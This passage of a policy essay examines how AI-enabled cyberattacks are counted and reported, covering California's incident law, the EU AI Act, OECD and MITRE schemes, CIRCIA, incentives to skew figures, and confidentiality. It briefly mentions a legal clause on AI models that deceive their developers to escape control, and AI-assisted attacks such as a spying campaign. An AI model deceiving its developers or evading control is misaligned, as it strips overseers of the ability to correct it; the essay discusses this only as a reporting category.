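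GTG-1002's spying campaign wouldn't meet this definition, because people approved its main steps. The Medicare breach caused no known damage on that scale. Even if criminals used one model in 5,000 separate attacks that each did $500,000 in damage, the $2.5 billion total wouldn't count, because no single incident would come near the threshold.

Another clause covers models that deceive their developers to escape control, except in tests designed to provoke this behaviour. It might apply to some cases like the Hugging Face break-in, but only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law was written to warn of disasters, so it would be a poor source of crime statistics.

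The reports are also brief. The state's reporting system has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can submit reports too, through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state will publish anonymised information about these incidents every year from 2027.

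The EU's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Its definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights law. A phishing email written with a chatbot would rarely qualify. If an attack qualified under both EU laws, the victim and the AI company would report it to different authorities, and somebody would have to match the two reports to avoid counting the attack twice.

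### Voluntary schemes and legal protection

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, and covers all kinds of harm, from biased hiring software to car crashes. Countries that adopted it could compare their AI incidents more easily, but they would need to add details specific to cyberattacks, such as the stages at which the attacker used AI.

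MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative, launched in 2024, lets organisations exchange anonymised reports of attacks and accidents involving AI systems. It mainly covers the security of those systems, so it is poorly suited to a case where a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware and attacks a bank that has no AI of its own.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which companies would exchange warnings about threats. A year later, the White House announced a group that would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That information should help members fix flaws, but it doesn't show how often attackers use AI to exploit them.

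Companies may also fear that admitting to an attack will get them sued. On 12 November, President Trump's AI task force discussed how to get infrastructure operators to describe attacks without that fear, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The task force has a subcommittee on incident reporting, but the discussion produced no new rule or legal protection, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

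CISA runs the government's main reporting form but is not on the White House's AI task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

Companies may also lose the protection of a 2015 law that shields them from liability when they share certain technical information about threats. As of mid-November, the law was due to expire on 11 December 2026. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that associations of infrastructure operators cited AI threats when they asked Congress to renew it for ten years. Renewal would preserve an incentive to share, but it would not make companies record the same details.

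### Proposals for a public collector

In 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to review US cyber strategy, recommended creating a Bureau of Cyber Statistics to collect and publish data on cyber incidents, much as other agencies do for employment and crime. A 2021 Senate bill would have created the bureau and required incident responders and insurers to supply data, but the bill did not become law.

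Collecting data from responders and insurers has a practical advantage over relying on victims. A few dozen companies that each handle hundreds of cases could learn one set of definitions, whereas most victims fill in a report only once. But small firms without insurance or professional investigators would be missing from the data. CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, instead requires victims to report to an agency whose main job is defence.

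The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which governments would combine signals from AI companies, cloud platforms and other businesses that run the infrastructure for AI agents. It would be modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, an existing scheme for sharing signals of online fraud. Combining these signals could show that three AI companies had each seen part of the same attack. The essay also proposes that governments collect their own evidence from incidents, so that they don't depend entirely on what companies choose to share.

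The proposed exchange needs fast signals, and a false alarm does little harm if someone checks it soon afterwards. The proposed statistics bureau can wait for investigations to finish, but it needs stable definitions and a known set of cases. The exchange's count of signals wouldn't be a count of attacks. It would also miss attacks made with open-weight models on private computers, so a public collector would still need evidence from victims.

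### Who gains from which figure?

Security vendors gain from high figures, as the withdrawn MIT Sloan paper's link to Safe Security illustrates. Public agencies that want bigger budgets also benefit from alarming totals, while governments that want to attract AI companies may prefer reassuring ones, so moving the work from a company to a ministry would not be enough to make the figures neutral.

Victims look less careless if an attack seems advanced. In January 2025, CISA proposed asking victims how prepared they had been, on a scale from "Unprepared" to "Well Prepared". A company could make itself look good by choosing the top answer and blaming AI for the breach. CIRCIA may reduce this temptation because it exempts reports from public records requests, so customers would not see them, and limits their use in regulatory enforcement.

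AI companies can choose most of what they publish about misuse. Reporting banned accounts makes a company look vigilant, so it has more reason to publish those cases than attacks it failed to notice. According to the essay on visibility, providers share findings only when doing so is in their interest. Their reports may still be accurate, but outsiders can't tell how the published cases differ from the rest.

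These incentives become stronger if a figure has consequences. The essay suggests that a government could require more safeguards for a model that had given attackers significant uplift in many attacks. Suppose the government did this for any model linked to more than 100 attacks a year, and relied on the companies' own counts.

| | Actual attacks | Share the company detects | Attacks it reports |
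|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 150 | 90% | 135 |
| Company B | 400 | 20% | 80 |

Company A would face new restrictions, even though Company B's model was involved in far more attacks. Company A could get below the limit by detecting only 60% of the attacks, which would reduce its count to 90 without preventing any attacks. An outside audit of how well each company detects misuse would make such undercounting harder, but the auditors would need access to confidential logs.

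Insurance could reverse the victims' incentive. If a policy excluded attacks carried out by AI agents, a victim would have reason to deny that an agent was involved, and the insurer would have reason to find one. If a policy paid extra for such attacks, those interests would switch. Either way, a change in policy wording could change the recorded share of AI-enabled attacks even if the attacks stayed the same.

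Financial incentives can also improve the evidence, since an insurer can make payment conditional on a proper investigation. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) quotes Nadya Bliss, who argues that the internet's early years showed incentives to be "key to developing a robust security ecosystem". For measurement, it would be better to pay companies for investigating thoroughly, whatever they find, than to pay according to whether AI was involved.

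### What should stay confidential?

Publishing every record would make the figures easier to check, but it could help attackers. Fein and colleagues report that some participants at CISA's public meetings in June worried about pooling details of companies' systems, defences and unfixed flaws in one database. Such a database would be valuable to an intruder even if CISA never published it. Descriptions of how investigators recognised an AI agent could also help attackers hide their use of one.

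Reporting also takes time, often while a company is still dealing with the attack. CISA estimated that 26,000 respondents would spend 198,250 hours a year on its general incident form, at a cost of about $8.9 million, or $340 each. At the same hourly cost, adding a question that took five minutes to answer would raise the total by roughly $97,000, or about 1%.

Investigating an attack to answer the questions on a reporting form could cost far more than filling in the form. A small company might have to pay for an investigation it didn't otherwise need, unless the form accepted "unknown". Participants in the June meetings also warned that broad reporting rules could flood CISA with reports of little value. A collector could avoid much of this burden by asking every victim a few basic questions and paying for a close examination of a random sample.

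Publishing totals would protect victims better than publishing full records. CIRCIA requires CISA to publish anonymised findings every quarter, and California will do so every year. But totals can still identify somebody when the numbers are small. Only a few companies make frontier models, so if California reported a single incident, readers might easily guess whose model it was. Statistical agencies often prevent this by merging small categories or withholding the figures for them.

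Mistakes are also harder to find when only totals are published. Critics could trace the error in the 80% ransomware figure only because the paper listed its groups and sources. A public collector could let approved researchers examine the underlying records under strict rules, as some governments do with tax and census data. Companies would have to trust those researchers, but outsiders could check the labels without publicly exposing the victims.

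Publishing later is another compromise, since details of a company's defences become less sensitive once it has fixed the flaws. But a long delay would make the figures less useful to defenders. An incident in February 2027 might not appear in California's annual report until 2028, and by then attackers could be using different models. A collector could publish provisional counts every quarter without revealing how investigators detected the attacks, and hold back the technical details for longer.
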